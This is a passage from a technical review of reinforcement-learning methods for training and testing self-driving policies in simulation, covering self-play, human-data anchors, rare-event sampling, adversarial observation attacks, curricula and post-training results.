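| Random disturbances to the cars' movement | Substantial | None |
| Road users in each world | 1 to 150 | 50 |
| Decisions per second | 3.3 | 15 |
| Neighbours each car observes | 20 | Up to 40 |
| Vehicle length | 0.8 to 7 m | 2 to 5.5 m |
| Vehicle size as the policy perceives it | True size | 10 cm larger on each side |
| Traffic lights | Random timing, sometimes off | CARLA's standard lights |
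| Collision weight | Random, 0 to 3 | 3 for everyone |

The researchers also started all vehicles with some space around them. These changes suit their stated goal of producing reliable simulated traffic, but they make the test a poor measure of how often the policy would crash among other drivers. Each car met only drivers with the same network and the same cautious settings. If it tended to pull out a little late, so did the others, and all of them had trained among cars that did the same.

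Each of the 44,097 Waymax scenes covers less than 100 metres, so the policy drove at most about 4,400 kilometres. It had five avoidable at-fault collisions, an average of at most 880 kilometres per collision. That average is very rough, because five collisions is a small number and faulty data contributed to some of them. But the self-play average is more than 3,000 times higher, and part of that gap must come from the difference in the other drivers.

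For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention that human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. It is tempting to divide one number by the other and conclude that the policy is 3.6 times safer than a person. The two figures count different things:

- GIGAFLOW counts every touch, while a police report usually requires something more serious. This difference favours the human drivers.
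- The human figure covers all roads, at all hours and in all weather. The policy drove on the maps it had trained on, with perfect information about its neighbours and tyres that never slide.
- Human drivers share the road with people who are drunk, tired or in a hurry. The policy shared it with careful copies of itself.

The researchers' figure for San Francisco is one crash per 24,800 kilometres, 33 times the national rate. If human crash rates vary that much with location alone, comparing the crash rate in a simulator with that of a whole country gives little evidence of which driver is safer.

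The 3 million kilometres are still an achievement for simulated traffic. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* describes a much smaller policy, with about 50,000 parameters, trained on 10,000 recorded Waymo scenes for a day on one GPU. The policy reached 99.8% of its goals in new scenes but crashed about every 10 kilometres.

### Conventions that people don't share

Self-play in chess prepares a player well for unfamiliar opponents. One player's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent who departs from best play can't harm a player who keeps to it. Driving, however, is what Cornelisse and colleagues call a *mixed-motive game*. Drivers have their own destinations, but they all want to avoid a crash, and they often have several equally good ways to do so, as long as everyone picks the same one.

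Suppose a parked truck blocks one side of a narrow street, and two cars approach from opposite directions. People generally expect the car with the truck on its side to wait. Copies of a policy might instead learn that whichever car is closer to the gap goes first. Give both cars +1 if they get through and −1 if they crash:

| | Other driver: blocked side waits | Other driver: closer car goes first |
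|---|---|---|
| Policy: blocked side waits | +1 | −1 in some cases |
| Policy: closer car goes first | −1 in some cases | +1 |

When every car is driven by a copy of the same policy, both conventions earn the full reward, so the reward doesn't favour the human one. Which one the policy learns can depend on chance events early in training. If it learns that the closer car goes first, and its car is closer to the gap but has the truck on its side, it will go at the same time as a human driver who expects it to give way. More kilometres among copies would not reveal this problem, because the copies all follow the same convention.

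Self-play programs for the cooperative card game Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy also developed conventions that worked well with copies of themselves but badly with people. Self-play alone gave the policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* no incentive to stop at stop signs.

GIGAFLOW's randomly chosen reward weights and impaired drivers reduce this risk somewhat, because a policy can't rely on another car to follow conventions if that car may be reckless or blind. But this mostly teaches the policy to be careful around others, and a careful driver can still confuse people by stopping when they expect it to go.

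### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues, mostly at New York University, tried to fix this with a very small amount of human data. Their method, *spiced self-play* (June 2026), has two stages. They first train an imitation policy, the *anchor*, on recordings of expert drivers. Then they freeze the anchor and train a new policy from scratch by self-play, with PPO and an extra penalty for driving differently from the anchor:

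loss = PPO loss + λ × average of KL(anchor ‖ policy)

The *KL divergence* measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For one observation it is

KL(anchor ‖ policy) = sum over actions of anchor(a) × log[anchor(a) / policy(a)]

Suppose the anchor would wait at a junction with probability 0.8 and go with probability 0.2. A policy that matches it has a KL of zero, one that waits half the time has a KL of 0.19, and one that waits a tenth of the time has a KL of 1.36. The penalty is the KL multiplied by the weight λ, which is 0.075, so the last policy's penalty is about 0.10. A weight this small can decide between two conventions that earn the same reward, but the policy can still depart from the anchor when following it would lead to a crash.

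The penalty applies in the situations the policy reaches, which human recordings often don't cover. The anchor may be a poor guide in unfamiliar situations, but self-play corrects many of its errors. On its own, an anchor trained on 30 minutes of driving completed 37% of the test scenes without colliding or leaving the road, while the policy trained with its help completed 97%.

The reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, with none of GIGAFLOW's other terms. Training ran for 20 billion steps, equivalent to 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer GPU.

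To test the policies, the researchers let each one control a single car in 10,000 new Waymo scenes, each nine seconds long, while everyone else followed the recordings. They compared the policies with SMART, a model trained by imitation on the whole Waymo training set, about 52 days of driving. The last column shows a separate test in which each method drove all the cars.

| Training | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Collisions among copies |
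|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no human data | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Self-play + 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Self-play + 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Self-play + 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Self-play + 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 6.1% |

Training with thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data hardly helped. The remaining collisions were also milder. The share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23% without human data to 2% with it.

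The anchor to human data also slowed the policies down, raising the average time to reach a goal from 3.8 seconds to 6.4. Discounting makes reaching a goal earlier worth more, so self-play cars hurry, whereas people mostly want to arrive on time. In the researchers' videos, the anchored cars kept longer following distances and yielded more often at junctions.

The human data didn't improve every measure, though. With 30 minutes of it, the policy left the road more than twice as often as without any, and the share of scenes it completed without an incident barely changed (96.8% against 96.7%). The 30 minutes also excludes the starting positions and destinations for self-play, which the researchers took from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. This variety mattered a great deal, as the at-fault rate was 14% when the policy had the same 30 minutes of human data but only 10 scenes to practise in.

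The test is limited because the recorded cars don't react. If the policy hesitates where the recorded person drove on, the car behind hits it. The at-fault rule excludes such collisions by counting only those where the other vehicle was in front of the policy's car and the policy was moving toward it. But it also excludes collisions where the policy cuts in sharply and gets hit from behind. Collisions not counted as the policy's fault rose from 0.6% of scenes without human data to 1.3% with 30 minutes of it. This may be because slower cars spend more time in the way of recorded cars that can't brake.

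Cornelisse and colleagues also ran ten trials on each of the 200 test scenes in which the recorded paths crossed most often. In these interactive scenes, anchored policies with at least 30 minutes of human data caused collisions 2.1 to 2.8% of the time, compared with 4.9% for self-play without human data. The imitation model's at-fault rate was about the same as the anchored policies', at 2.7%, although the researchers write that their method keeps its lead over imitation in these scenes. The anchored policies reached their destinations without incident far more often, 93 to 95% of the time compared with 43% for the imitation model.

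The anchor helped less when the researchers replaced the recordings with IDM cars, which react. The at-fault rate in the interactive scenes was 3.8% without human data and 2.2 to 3.6% with it. So some of the gain seems to come from keeping out of the way of recorded human paths, and it is unclear how much comes from being easier for people to deal with. The policies trained only against recordings, and so never against a driver who reacts, did even better on the non-interactive version of the test, with at-fault rates of 0.2 to 0.3%.

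### Borrowing a larger model's sense of human driving

Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky used an anchor before spiced self-play did. Their 2024 method, *human-regularized PPO* (HR-PPO), also penalises a self-play policy for deviating from an imitation policy. Their simulator ran at only 2,000 steps per second, so they trained for 140 million steps on 200 scenes, which took five days. Spiced self-play used over 140 times as many steps.

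Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, replaced the small anchor with a large model. Their reference is CAT-K, an imitation model trained on the full Waymo dataset. It observes the whole scene and gives a probability for every possible next movement of every road user. Their method, SPACeR, uses it twice. It adds a bonus to the reward at every step,

reward = task reward + α × log reference(a)

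where a is the movement the policy chose, and it adds a KL penalty to the PPO objective. If the reference gives a movement a probability of 0.8, the logarithm is −0.22. For a movement with probability 0.05 it is −3.0. Every car therefore gets feedback on every step, which eases the credit assignment problem. Chang and colleagues found that with this feedback they could drop the reward for reaching the goal without losing performance.

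SPACeR also reverses the KL divergence, using KL(policy ‖ reference). When people have more than one habit, this lets a policy settle on one of them, whereas the KL in spiced self-play pushes it to keep some of each. Suppose half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A policy that always passes on the left has a KL of log 2, or 0.69, in SPACeR's version. In the other version, the KL grows without limit as the policy's probability of passing on the right approaches zero.

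Waymo's benchmark for simulated traffic scores how realistic such policies are on a scale from 0 to 1. A method gets about one second of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. The score is higher if the recorded speeds, distances and positions on the road were likely under the simulation. In the 2023 version, recorded human behavior scored 0.72, GIGAFLOW scored 0.62, and cars that never moved scored 0.50. Small differences in score therefore cover a large part of the useful range.

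The next table shows results for vehicles on the 2024 version. The last column gives the average distance between the simulated and recorded positions in the closest simulated run. The TerraZero figures come from Wu and colleagues, who took the others from Chang and colleagues.

| Method | Use of human driving | Realism | Collision rate | Distance from recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with PPO | None in the reward or penalty | 0.710 | 3.8% | 12.7 m |
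| HR-PPO | Small imitation anchor | 0.716 | 4.4% | 12.3 m |
| SPACeR | Large imitation model | 0.741 | 3.6% | 4.1 m |
| TerraZero | None | 0.740 | 0.6% | 6.1 m |
| CAT-K | Direct imitation | 0.766 | 6% | 1.5 m |

SPACeR closes more than half of the realism gap between plain self-play and the large model. Its network has about 65,000 parameters and simulates about 212 scenes per second on one GPU, compared with 22.5 for the imitation models. Cornelisse and colleagues object that pedestrians and cyclists in SPACeR's main training runs followed recordings, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the reference model from that of the recorded people.

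HR-PPO barely improved on plain self-play here. Small anchors of human data may still work, since Cornelisse and colleagues later saw a much larger gain from one with far more self-play. In their own run of the realism benchmark, 30 minutes of human data raised the score from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data didn't raise it further.

### Whether human data is needed

TerraZero was nearly as realistic as SPACeR without imitating human drivers. Both come from Applied Intuition and share some researchers. In TerraZero, Wu and colleagues use recordings only for the shape of real roads. They place learning cars, pedestrians and cyclists on those roads at random and add scripted elements, including IDM cars with varying driving styles, jaywalkers, parked vehicles, crashed cars and construction zones. The scripted elements are partly meant to keep the learners from developing habits that only work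 among copies of themselves. In 30% of cases, a learning vehicle isn't shown its goal, so it has to drive sensibly without knowing it.

They argue against using human data because recordings mostly show uneventful driving, and Waymo's contain very few cyclists and incomplete information about traffic lights. A policy tied to the recordings has the same gaps and can't explore freely, while one trained without that constraint can practise any situation the simulator can produce.

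The results support Wu and colleagues on safety and skill. TerraZero scored 94.19 on the nuPlan benchmark where GIGAFLOW scored 93.8. It also scored 70.87 on InterPlan, a set of unusual nuPlan scenes such as accident sites, where the best earlier method scored 63.66. The official InterPlan test has only 80 scenes, but TerraZero scored nearly the same on a larger set of 335. On the realism benchmark, its cars collided about a sixth as often as SPACeR's. Part of this difference may come from computing power, since TerraZero was trained on 32 GPUs and SPACeR on one.

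Pedestrians and cyclists are harder than cars to simulate realistically without data. On the realism benchmark for these road users, TerraZero scored 0.688, closer to HR-PPO (0.668) than to SPACeR (0.729). That makes sense, because lanes and traffic rules constrain cars much more than they constrain pedestrians.

Cornelisse and colleagues argue that training without demonstrations shifts the work to the engineers. GIGAFLOW needed nine weighted reward terms, plus random variation in many of the simulator's settings, and TerraZero's reward follows GIGAFLOW's. Engineers have to add terms until the cars drive acceptably, and a set of terms that works in one place may fail in another. Half an hour of recorded human driving replaces most of that effort and includes conventions that nobody thought to write down.

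A policy trained with "zero human demonstrations" can still rely on human knowledge. Wu and colleagues describe their policy as having learned to drive on the left without explicit supervision. However, the maps contain the direction of every lane, and the reward penalises driving against it, so a policy that follows lanes will drive on the left in Singapore. It is useful that the policy adapts to a new country without retraining, but it relies on a convention that people had already written into the map.

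Much of the disagreement is therefore about which conventions engineers can write down. Lane direction, red lights and stop signs are easy to put into a map or a reward. It is much harder to write a rule for how long to wait before taking a gap, or for how a driver shows that they are letting someone through. If such habits matter a lot for safety, some human data is probably the easiest way to teach them. If a careful driver can get by without them, TerraZero's approach has the advantage of not depending on recordings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, whose GIGAFLOW policy used no human data, suggest combining self-play with recorded driving to make policies more robust and help them transfer to real roads.

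The available tests can't settle this because they replace people with recordings, rules or statistics. The realism score measures how closely simulated traffic resembles human traffic, and CAT-K leads on it despite colliding more often than the self-play policies. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is still unclear how far results with recorded and rule-based drivers carry over to the road.

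## Practising rare and dangerous situations on purpose

Well-trained cars rarely put each other in danger, so engineers stage emergencies for the policy to practise. They can make other drivers cut in, falsify the car's observations at a bad moment, or send the policy back to the scenes where it last crashed. This gives the policy more useful practice per hour of computing, but training in a world more dangerous than the real one can make it worse at ordinary driving.

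### A hundred crashes

Measuring a crash rate is simpler than learning to lower it, and even that is expensive when crashes are rare. Suppose a policy crashes once in a million simulated drives, and engineers want to measure that rate to within 10%. If they run N random drives with crash probability p, they expect Np crashes, and chance moves the count up or down by about √(Np). The relative error ε is therefore about 1/√(Np), which gives

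N = 1/(p × ε²)

An error of 10% takes 100 crashes, and 100 crashes take 100 million drives.

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, cut this number with *importance sampling*. They draw the other drivers' starting positions and behaviour from a more dangerous distribution than normal traffic, and count each crash with a weight:

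w = P₀(drive) / P_θ(drive)

P₀ is the probability of that drive in normal traffic, and P_θ is its probability under the dangerous distribution. Suppose one drive in a hundred under the dangerous distribution ends in a crash, and each crash has a weight of 1/10,000. Then 10,000 drives produce 100 crashes, and the estimated crash rate is 100 × 1/10,000 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million. The engineers get the same precision as they would in normal traffic with a ten-thousandth of the drives.

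O'Kelly and colleagues first have to find a suitable distribution of drives to simulate. The ideal one would produce only crashes, in the same proportions as normal traffic, but computing it requires already knowing the crash rate. They approach it by simulating a batch of drives, picking out the few percent in which the cars came closest to colliding, shifting the distribution towards drives like those, and repeating.

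The test used a highway scene in which a neural policy drove the car and the surrounding traffic imitated recorded drivers. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling, a useful gain but far below 10,000.

One obstacle is that the weights can differ enormously, because a drive's weight is the product of one factor for every random choice in it. Suppose another driver makes 20 decisions in a scene. In normal traffic each is aggressive with probability 0.1, and the engineers raise this to 0.5. Each aggressive decision then multiplies the weight by 0.2, and each calm one multiplies it by 1.8. A crash in a drive with five aggressive decisions counts 59,049 times as much as a crash in a drive with ten. But about 18% of drives have ten aggressive decisions and only 1.5% have five, so a few crashes can determine the estimate. Longer scenes with more drivers make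 this worse. O'Kelly and colleagues had to restrict which features of the traffic their method could change.

The weights also depend on P₀, the model of normal traffic. If P₀ has the wrong rate of cut-ins, the estimate will be wrong too, however many drives the engineers simulate.

### Why learning is harder than counting

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argue in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that to hold a learned policy's accidents to a probability of p, the penalty for an accident has to be much larger than 1/p. In their example, a car learning to overtake earns a return between −1 and 1 for a drive without an accident and −r for a drive with one. Accidents then lower the average return by pr. When r is much smaller than 1/p, this reduction is negligible, and training may favour a reckless policy that completes more overtakes. For one accident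 in a billion drives, the penalty would have to be well over a billion points.

A huge penalty that almost never occurs makes the return extremely noisy. Their lemma gives a lower limit on its variance:

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the average of the squares, and the average return can't be further from zero than pr + (1 − p). The variance is therefore at least pr² − (pr + 1 − p)². With r = 1/p, this lower bound is 1/p − (2 − p)², or about 999,996 when p is one in a million. With r = 10/p, it is about 100 million. So the lemma holds, and the variance grows at least as fast as 1/p. With a variance of a million, engineers need 100 million drives to estimate the average return to within 0.1, the same number as before, because the noise again comes from the few crashes.

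The usual remedy for noisy returns is to subtract a critic's estimates from them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this only moves the problem to the critic, which must learn its estimates from the same rare, huge penalties. Any algorithm that learns from its own drives also needs 1/p drives, on average, to see one accident, where p is the probability of an accident on each drive.

The claim that the penalty must exceed 1/p is the weaker part of the argument, because it assumes that reckless driving earns a large reward. If a reckless policy gains 0.1 points per drive and adds one accident per 10,000 drives, the penalty has to exceed 1,000. If it gains only 0.001 points, a penalty of just over 10 is enough. This is probably why GIGAFLOW's cars crashed so rarely with a collision penalty of only a few points. The average wait of 1/p drives for an accident is the same whatever the penalty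 is.

A fast simulator can measure how often some rare events happen simply by running enough drives. GIGAFLOW simulates 4.4 billion steps an hour, so it can run 100 million ten-second drives in about 45 minutes, enough to measure an event with a probability of one in a million. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, the same precision would take a month, and the result would apply to only one version of a policy that changes with every round of training. Generating realistic images is much slower. At the speed NVIDIA gives for its video generator OmniDreams, 100 million such drives would take 16 GPUs about nine years. Crashes also become rarer as the policy improves, so a simulator of any speed needs more and more time to measure them.

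### Learning only from the dangerous moments

Dangerous moments are rare, and they take countless forms because weather, road layout and the behaviour of other people combine in many ways. Most data therefore contain very little about any of them. Liu and Feng (2024) call this combination of problems the *curse of rarity* in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*.

Their main theorem concerns the gradient, the direction in which training changes the network. Split the recorded steps into dangerous ones and ordinary ones, and suppose the ordinary ones contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Engineers can then ignore the ordinary steps without changing the average gradient, and they get a less noisy estimate of it. If the gradients of single steps are also about equally large in both groups, the variance falls by a factor of at least 10^r, where r is the rarity:

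r = −log₁₀(probability of a dangerous step)

If one step in a million is dangerous, r is 6 and the variance falls a millionfold.

The reduction in variance depends heavily on the assumption that the gradients are equally large. In the earlier example of a junction crash, the step in which the car pulled out pushed the network 650 times as hard as a step on a straight road. The variance depends on the squares of these pushes, which differ by a factor of 422,500. If one step in a million is of the dangerous kind, dropping all the others cuts the variance by a factor of about 3.4. Liu and Feng write that their assumption holds best at the start of learning, when the network's numbers are still random. But a driving policy that learns from scratch crashes constantly at that stage, so danger isn't rare yet.

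The theorem is better suited to training traffic to test a car. Feng, Sun and colleagues published this method in *Nature* in 2023 as *dense reinforcement learning*. The learner controls the surrounding vehicles and is trained to make the car under test fail. That car already drives well, so crashes are rare even at the start of training, when the network controlling the traffic is still random. The learner trains only on states that a safety measure marks as critical. Liu and Feng report that this greatly reduced the variance of the gradient, both in theory and in experiments. The method makes testing more efficient, but the car improves only if engineers then train it on the failures the test finds.

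GIGAFLOW's advantage filter also discards uneventful steps, but it needs no definition of danger because it selects steps by the size of the critic's errors. Dense reinforcement learning needs a definition, and Liu and Feng say that finding one is hard and depends on the task. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, found that existing predictors of danger tend either to be too conservative or to overlook critical events. Rarity explains much of this. If one moment in a million is critical, a predictor that raises a false alarm at 0.1% of ordinary moments produces about 1,000 false alarms for every critical moment.

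### Attacks at the worst moment

In dense reinforcement learning, the traffic attacks a car whose controller is already trained. Engineers can also train the car and its attacker together. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* with a method called criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning (CARRL), in which the attacker falsifies what the car observes instead of changing the traffic.

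The car has to turn left across traffic in a simple simulator. It observes 26 numbers, including its own speed and the distance and speed of its six nearest neighbours, and controls only how hard it accelerates or brakes. At each step the attacker chooses whether to attack and selects a target acceleration for the car. When it attacks, a separate calculation changes the 26 numbers slightly, within a fixed limit, to push the car's policy towards that target. The attacker can attack at most five times in a drive of up to 30 steps, so it has to learn when to attack. It earns a point only when the car crashes. The car earns points for speed and loses one for a crash.

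Wei and colleagues train the attacker and the car's policy in turns. Because attacks are rare, they store the attacked steps separately and draw half of each training batch from them. They also penalise the policy if its response to a falsified observation differs too much from its response to the true one. The table shows how often each policy crashed in 500 test drives per training run.

| Limit on each false reading | CARRL | Best other method | Ordinary PPO |
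|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 3.7% | 31.8% | 82.2% |
| 0.05 | 4.4% | 50.5% | 87.3% |
| 0.07 | 38.7% | 61.3% | 90.0% |

Wei and colleagues summarise this as a reduction in the collision rate of at least 22.66%. That figure is a difference in percentage points, taken from the last row, where CARRL's rate is 37% lower than the next best. The PPO column may be more instructive, because the policy never crashed in its tests but crashed on more than four drives out of five when an attacker could falsify up to five observations.

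Faulty sensors on a real car would do less damage than this attacker, because their errors aren't timed for the worst moment or chosen to cause the worst action. The attacker could also use the car's own network to compute each false reading. The tests cover only one manoeuvre among rule-based cars. The extra protection also made the car slower even without attacks, with CARRL averaging 11.0 m/s through the turn, compared with 13.0 m/s for PPO.

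Wei and colleagues also trained a version under attack at every step. It drove more recklessly than CARRL and crashed more often, even without attacks. They attribute this to a lack of ordinary driving in its training data.

### Choosing which scenes to practise

A gentler approach leaves the scenes as they are and uses a schedule, called a *curriculum*, to change how often the policy practises each one. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) adds a curriculum to GPUDrive, a fast simulator in which copies of one policy drive all the cars in scenes from Waymo's recordings. Training normally draws scenes uniformly at random, which wastes time on scenes that the policy has mastered or can't yet handle at all.

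Their method gives each scene a score and ranks the scenes. Half the time it looks for scenes it hasn't tried, as long as there are any, and otherwise it replays old ones, favouring those with a high rank or a long time since their last use. One of the scores is

p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of cars in the scene that reach their goals. A scene in which half the cars succeed scores 0.25, and one in which 99% succeed scores about 0.01. If none succeed, the score is 0, so the policy doesn't spend its time on impossible scenes. Another score compares the best return a car has ever achieved in the scene with the critic's current estimates.

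Replay works best when it favours high-ranked scenes only mildly. A scene's chance of replay is proportional to its rank raised to the power −1/β. With β = 1, the top of the range in earlier work, the first-ranked scene is 1,000 times as likely to be replayed as the thousandth. Koprulu and colleagues got better results with β at 2 or 4, and at 4 the first scene is only 5.6 times as likely.

With 1,000 training scenes, the best curriculum needed a billion fewer steps and 77% less time than uniform sampling to reach a 99% success rate on new scenes. With 80,000 scenes it needed 72% fewer steps, although favouring the scenes with the most vehicles worked equally well at that scale.

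These are gains in speed, and the evidence on safety is thinner. Koprulu and colleagues report collision rates near zero late in training, but a collision doesn't end the drive in GPUDrive, so a car that crashes and then reaches its goal counts as a success. The test scenes are also easy, because Waymo withholds most of each test recording and the goals are only about one second of driving ahead.

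Picking the scenes with the most crashes was a poor curriculum. One score ranked scenes by the average size of their advantages, which rises with every collision penalty, and it barely beat uniform sampling in the 1,000-scene experiment. Replaying only the 100 top-ranked scenes caused more collisions early in training, because the policy trained less on other scenes where it still made mistakes.

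The curricula also made the policies drive less realistically. On Waymo's realism benchmark, the uniformly trained policy scored 0.689, while those trained with curricula scored 0.628 to 0.657. Most of the drop came from the component that compares how often cars leave the road, which fell from 0.90 to between 0.69 and 0.80. The collision component hardly changed.

### Correcting a policy that already drives

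A policy that has first learned to imitate people doesn't need billions of steps to discover lanes and traffic lights, so engineers can focus reinforcement learning on its failures. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed this order in 2016. They initialised a policy by imitation and improved it through self-play on a double merge, where cars from both sides have to cross over. This was a demonstration, and they didn't compare it with other methods. Harmel and colleagues later used the same order at Zoox with far more data. Engineers now call the second stage *post-training*. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines it as training that aims for good closed-loop behaviour rather than a close match to recorded data.

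Such a policy usually drives from camera images, so the practice scenes need images too. In 2025, a system called RAD applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a policy of this kind in streets reconstructed with 3D Gaussian splatting. In *World Engine* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues combine reconstructed streets with a search for the policy's weak points.

1. They train a policy of 58 million parameters to imitate about 50,000 recorded scenes from nuPlan.
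2. They run it on those same scenes in a simple simulator and collect the ones where it hits something or leaves the road. There were 5,340.
3. They rebuild these scenes as photorealistic simulations.
4. A second network, trained on recorded traffic, generates new behaviour for the other road users. Engineers can give a car a destination, so that it has to cut in, or nudge the traffic towards near-collisions.
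5. The policy practises in the results, with rewards for safety, comfort and progress. A KL penalty keeps it close to the imitation policy, and ordinary recorded driving makes up part of the data.

The last stage took 11 hours, and the imitation stage took 179. Li and colleagues then tested the policy in 288 simulated scenes from recordings it hadn't trained on. Each scene lasted four seconds and was chosen because policies tend to fail there. The researchers also trained several alternatives for comparison.

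| Training after imitation | No crash, stayed on road | Progress | Overall driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary recorded scenes | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Rare recorded scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Interactive rare scenes, no generated traffic | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Full method | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

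The full method reduced the number of failed scenes from about 76 to 32. Choosing test scenes for their difficulty can make any retrained policy look better than it is, since some of the original failures will have been bad luck. But the policies that trained further on recorded scenes didn't improve, so luck doesn't explain much of the gain.

Li and colleagues' policy also outperformed one that had imitated twice as many scenes. They estimated that the gain was equivalent to having 14 times as much data, but they got that figure by extending a curve far beyond the 103,000 scenes they had.

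They repeated the process at Huawei on a driver-assistance system that runs in more than a million cars. The starting policy had learned from 80,000 hours of driving, and one in six clips in the second stage came from the generator. The project's web page reports a 45.5% reduction in the simulated collision rate, but according to *World Engine*, that figure applies to cut-ins, in 643 rare test cases. Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8% and collisions at intersections by 24.1%. In 10,986 ordinary cases, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2%. Li and colleagues give only percentages, not the number of collisions. A fall from 11 collisions to 6 is a 45.5% reduction, and so is a fall from 110 to 60, but the first could easily be chance.

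On about 200 kilometres of road in Shanghai, the retrained policy needed no interventions and the original needed one, after it failed to react to a car cutting in. If the retrained policy had been no better, and needed one intervention per 200 kilometres on average, it would still have had a 37% chance of needing none over that distance.

The method also worked for only one round. When Li and colleagues looked for new failures in the smaller policy and trained it on those, it became unstable. They suspect it was too small to learn the corrections without losing earlier skills.

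### What NVIDIA and Waymo have published

Companies describe similar schemes with fewer measurements. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026) announces AlpaGym, an open-source program for reinforcement learning in the AlpaSim simulator. It trains policies with GRPO, which has the policy attempt the same situation several times and makes the better attempts more likely, without a critic. A traffic model based on CAT-K makes the other cars react. NVIDIA says this exposes errors that recorded data miss, but the announcement doesn't compare collision rates for policies trained with and without AlpaGym.

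Waymo describes its training scheme in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. It builds three systems from one large model: a Driver that plans the car's path, a Simulator, and a Critic that judges the driving. This Critic is a separate evaluation system with a broader role than the critic in PPO. Waymo uses large versions of each system to train smaller ones that are fast enough to use.

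Waymo describes two loops. In the inner loop, the Driver practises in the Simulator by reinforcement learning, and the Critic helps supply the rewards. The outer loop starts on real roads. The Critic flags poor driving by Waymo's driverless cars, engineers generate better alternatives and train the Driver on them, and the Simulator and Critic check the result before release. This loop finds mistakes that Waymo's own system makes when driving without a human, which a search of recorded human driving would not find.

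In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo writes that without a good Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic are all derived from the same model. If that model is wrong about some kind of situation, the Driver could handle it badly, the Simulator could portray it wrongly and the Critic could rate the result as good. The outer loop protects against this only to the extent that evidence from the road bypasses the Critic, such as the rider complaints Waymo also uses.

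Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That result covers the whole service, including lidar, maps and a separate check on every planned path, so we can't tell from it how much reinforcement learning contributed. Waymo also writes that no amount of simulation can replace miles driven without a human in the car.

### What too much danger does to ordinary driving

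A policy learns from training how often danger occurs, as well as how to respond to it. Suppose that one in 10,000 cars waiting in a side road pulls out without looking on real streets, but one in ten does in training. If the policy loses 0.05 points for slowing down and 20 for crashing, slowing down is worthwhile only when the risk is above 0.05/20, or one in 400. The best policy for real streets would therefore drive on, but the best policy for the training world slows down for every waiting car, and it will do the same on the road.

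Training on a situation at an unrealistic frequency does harm only where the policy has to guess what will happen next. Once the other car starts to move, the policy can observe the movement, and braking is right no matter how rare the situation is. Engineers can therefore oversample those last seconds without much distortion.

Several of the results above suggest overcaution. The policy that trained on synthetic replays in *World Engine* avoided failure in 87.2% of the rare scenes, up from 73.7%, but its progress score fell from 46.7 to 32.5. A car can usually pass a four-second test by hanging back. Adding generated traffic to the interactive scenes raised the success rate by 11 points but lowered progress from 56.7 to 47.7. CARRL's car drove 15% slower than PPO's when nobody was attacking it. Some of this caution may be justified, but a test that counts only crashes doesn't measure how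 much progress or speed the car gives up.

Importance weights can correct for how often the simulator produces rare events. In the side-road example, a drive in which the car pulls out gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, and any other drive gets 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. The average penalty for not slowing is then 0.1 × 0.001 × 20 = 0.002 points, the same as on real streets, so the policy no longer slows for every waiting car. Training still includes 1,000 times as many pull-outs as normal traffic would, and the policy learns from them with less noise.

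This works only if someone knows how often waiting cars really pull out. If one in 300 does, rather than one in 10,000, slowing down is the right choice, and recordings may contain too few cases to tell which rate is correct. The weights also become erratic in long scenes with many road users. Liu and Feng write that importance sampling can be severely inefficient there, and that many methods therefore handle only short segments with a few moving objects. The correction also makes emergencies count for little again. A policy that mishandles every pull-out loses only 0.002 points per waiting car, so the designer must again decide how large the penalty should be.

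Li and colleagues instead rely on the ordinary driving in the training data and the KL penalty to keep the policy from drifting far from human habits. The policy doesn't learn from these safeguards how often cars really pull out. Engineers have to choose the share of ordinary driving and the strength of the penalty.

Invented dangers can also be impossible to escape. If a car pulls out 10 metres ahead of a policy driving at 50 km/h, the policy cannot avoid a crash, because braking at 5 m/s² takes 19 metres. It could avoid such crashes only by never exceeding 36 km/h where a car might appear, which is reasonable beside a row of parked cars but far too slow on a main road. Rewarding an attacker for every crash doesn't steer it towards avoidable ones, so engineers have to restrain it, as Wei and colleagues did with their limit of five strikes. The p × (1 − p) score filters out impossible scenes,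 but it also drops scenes that are merely too hard for now, at least until the method tries them again.

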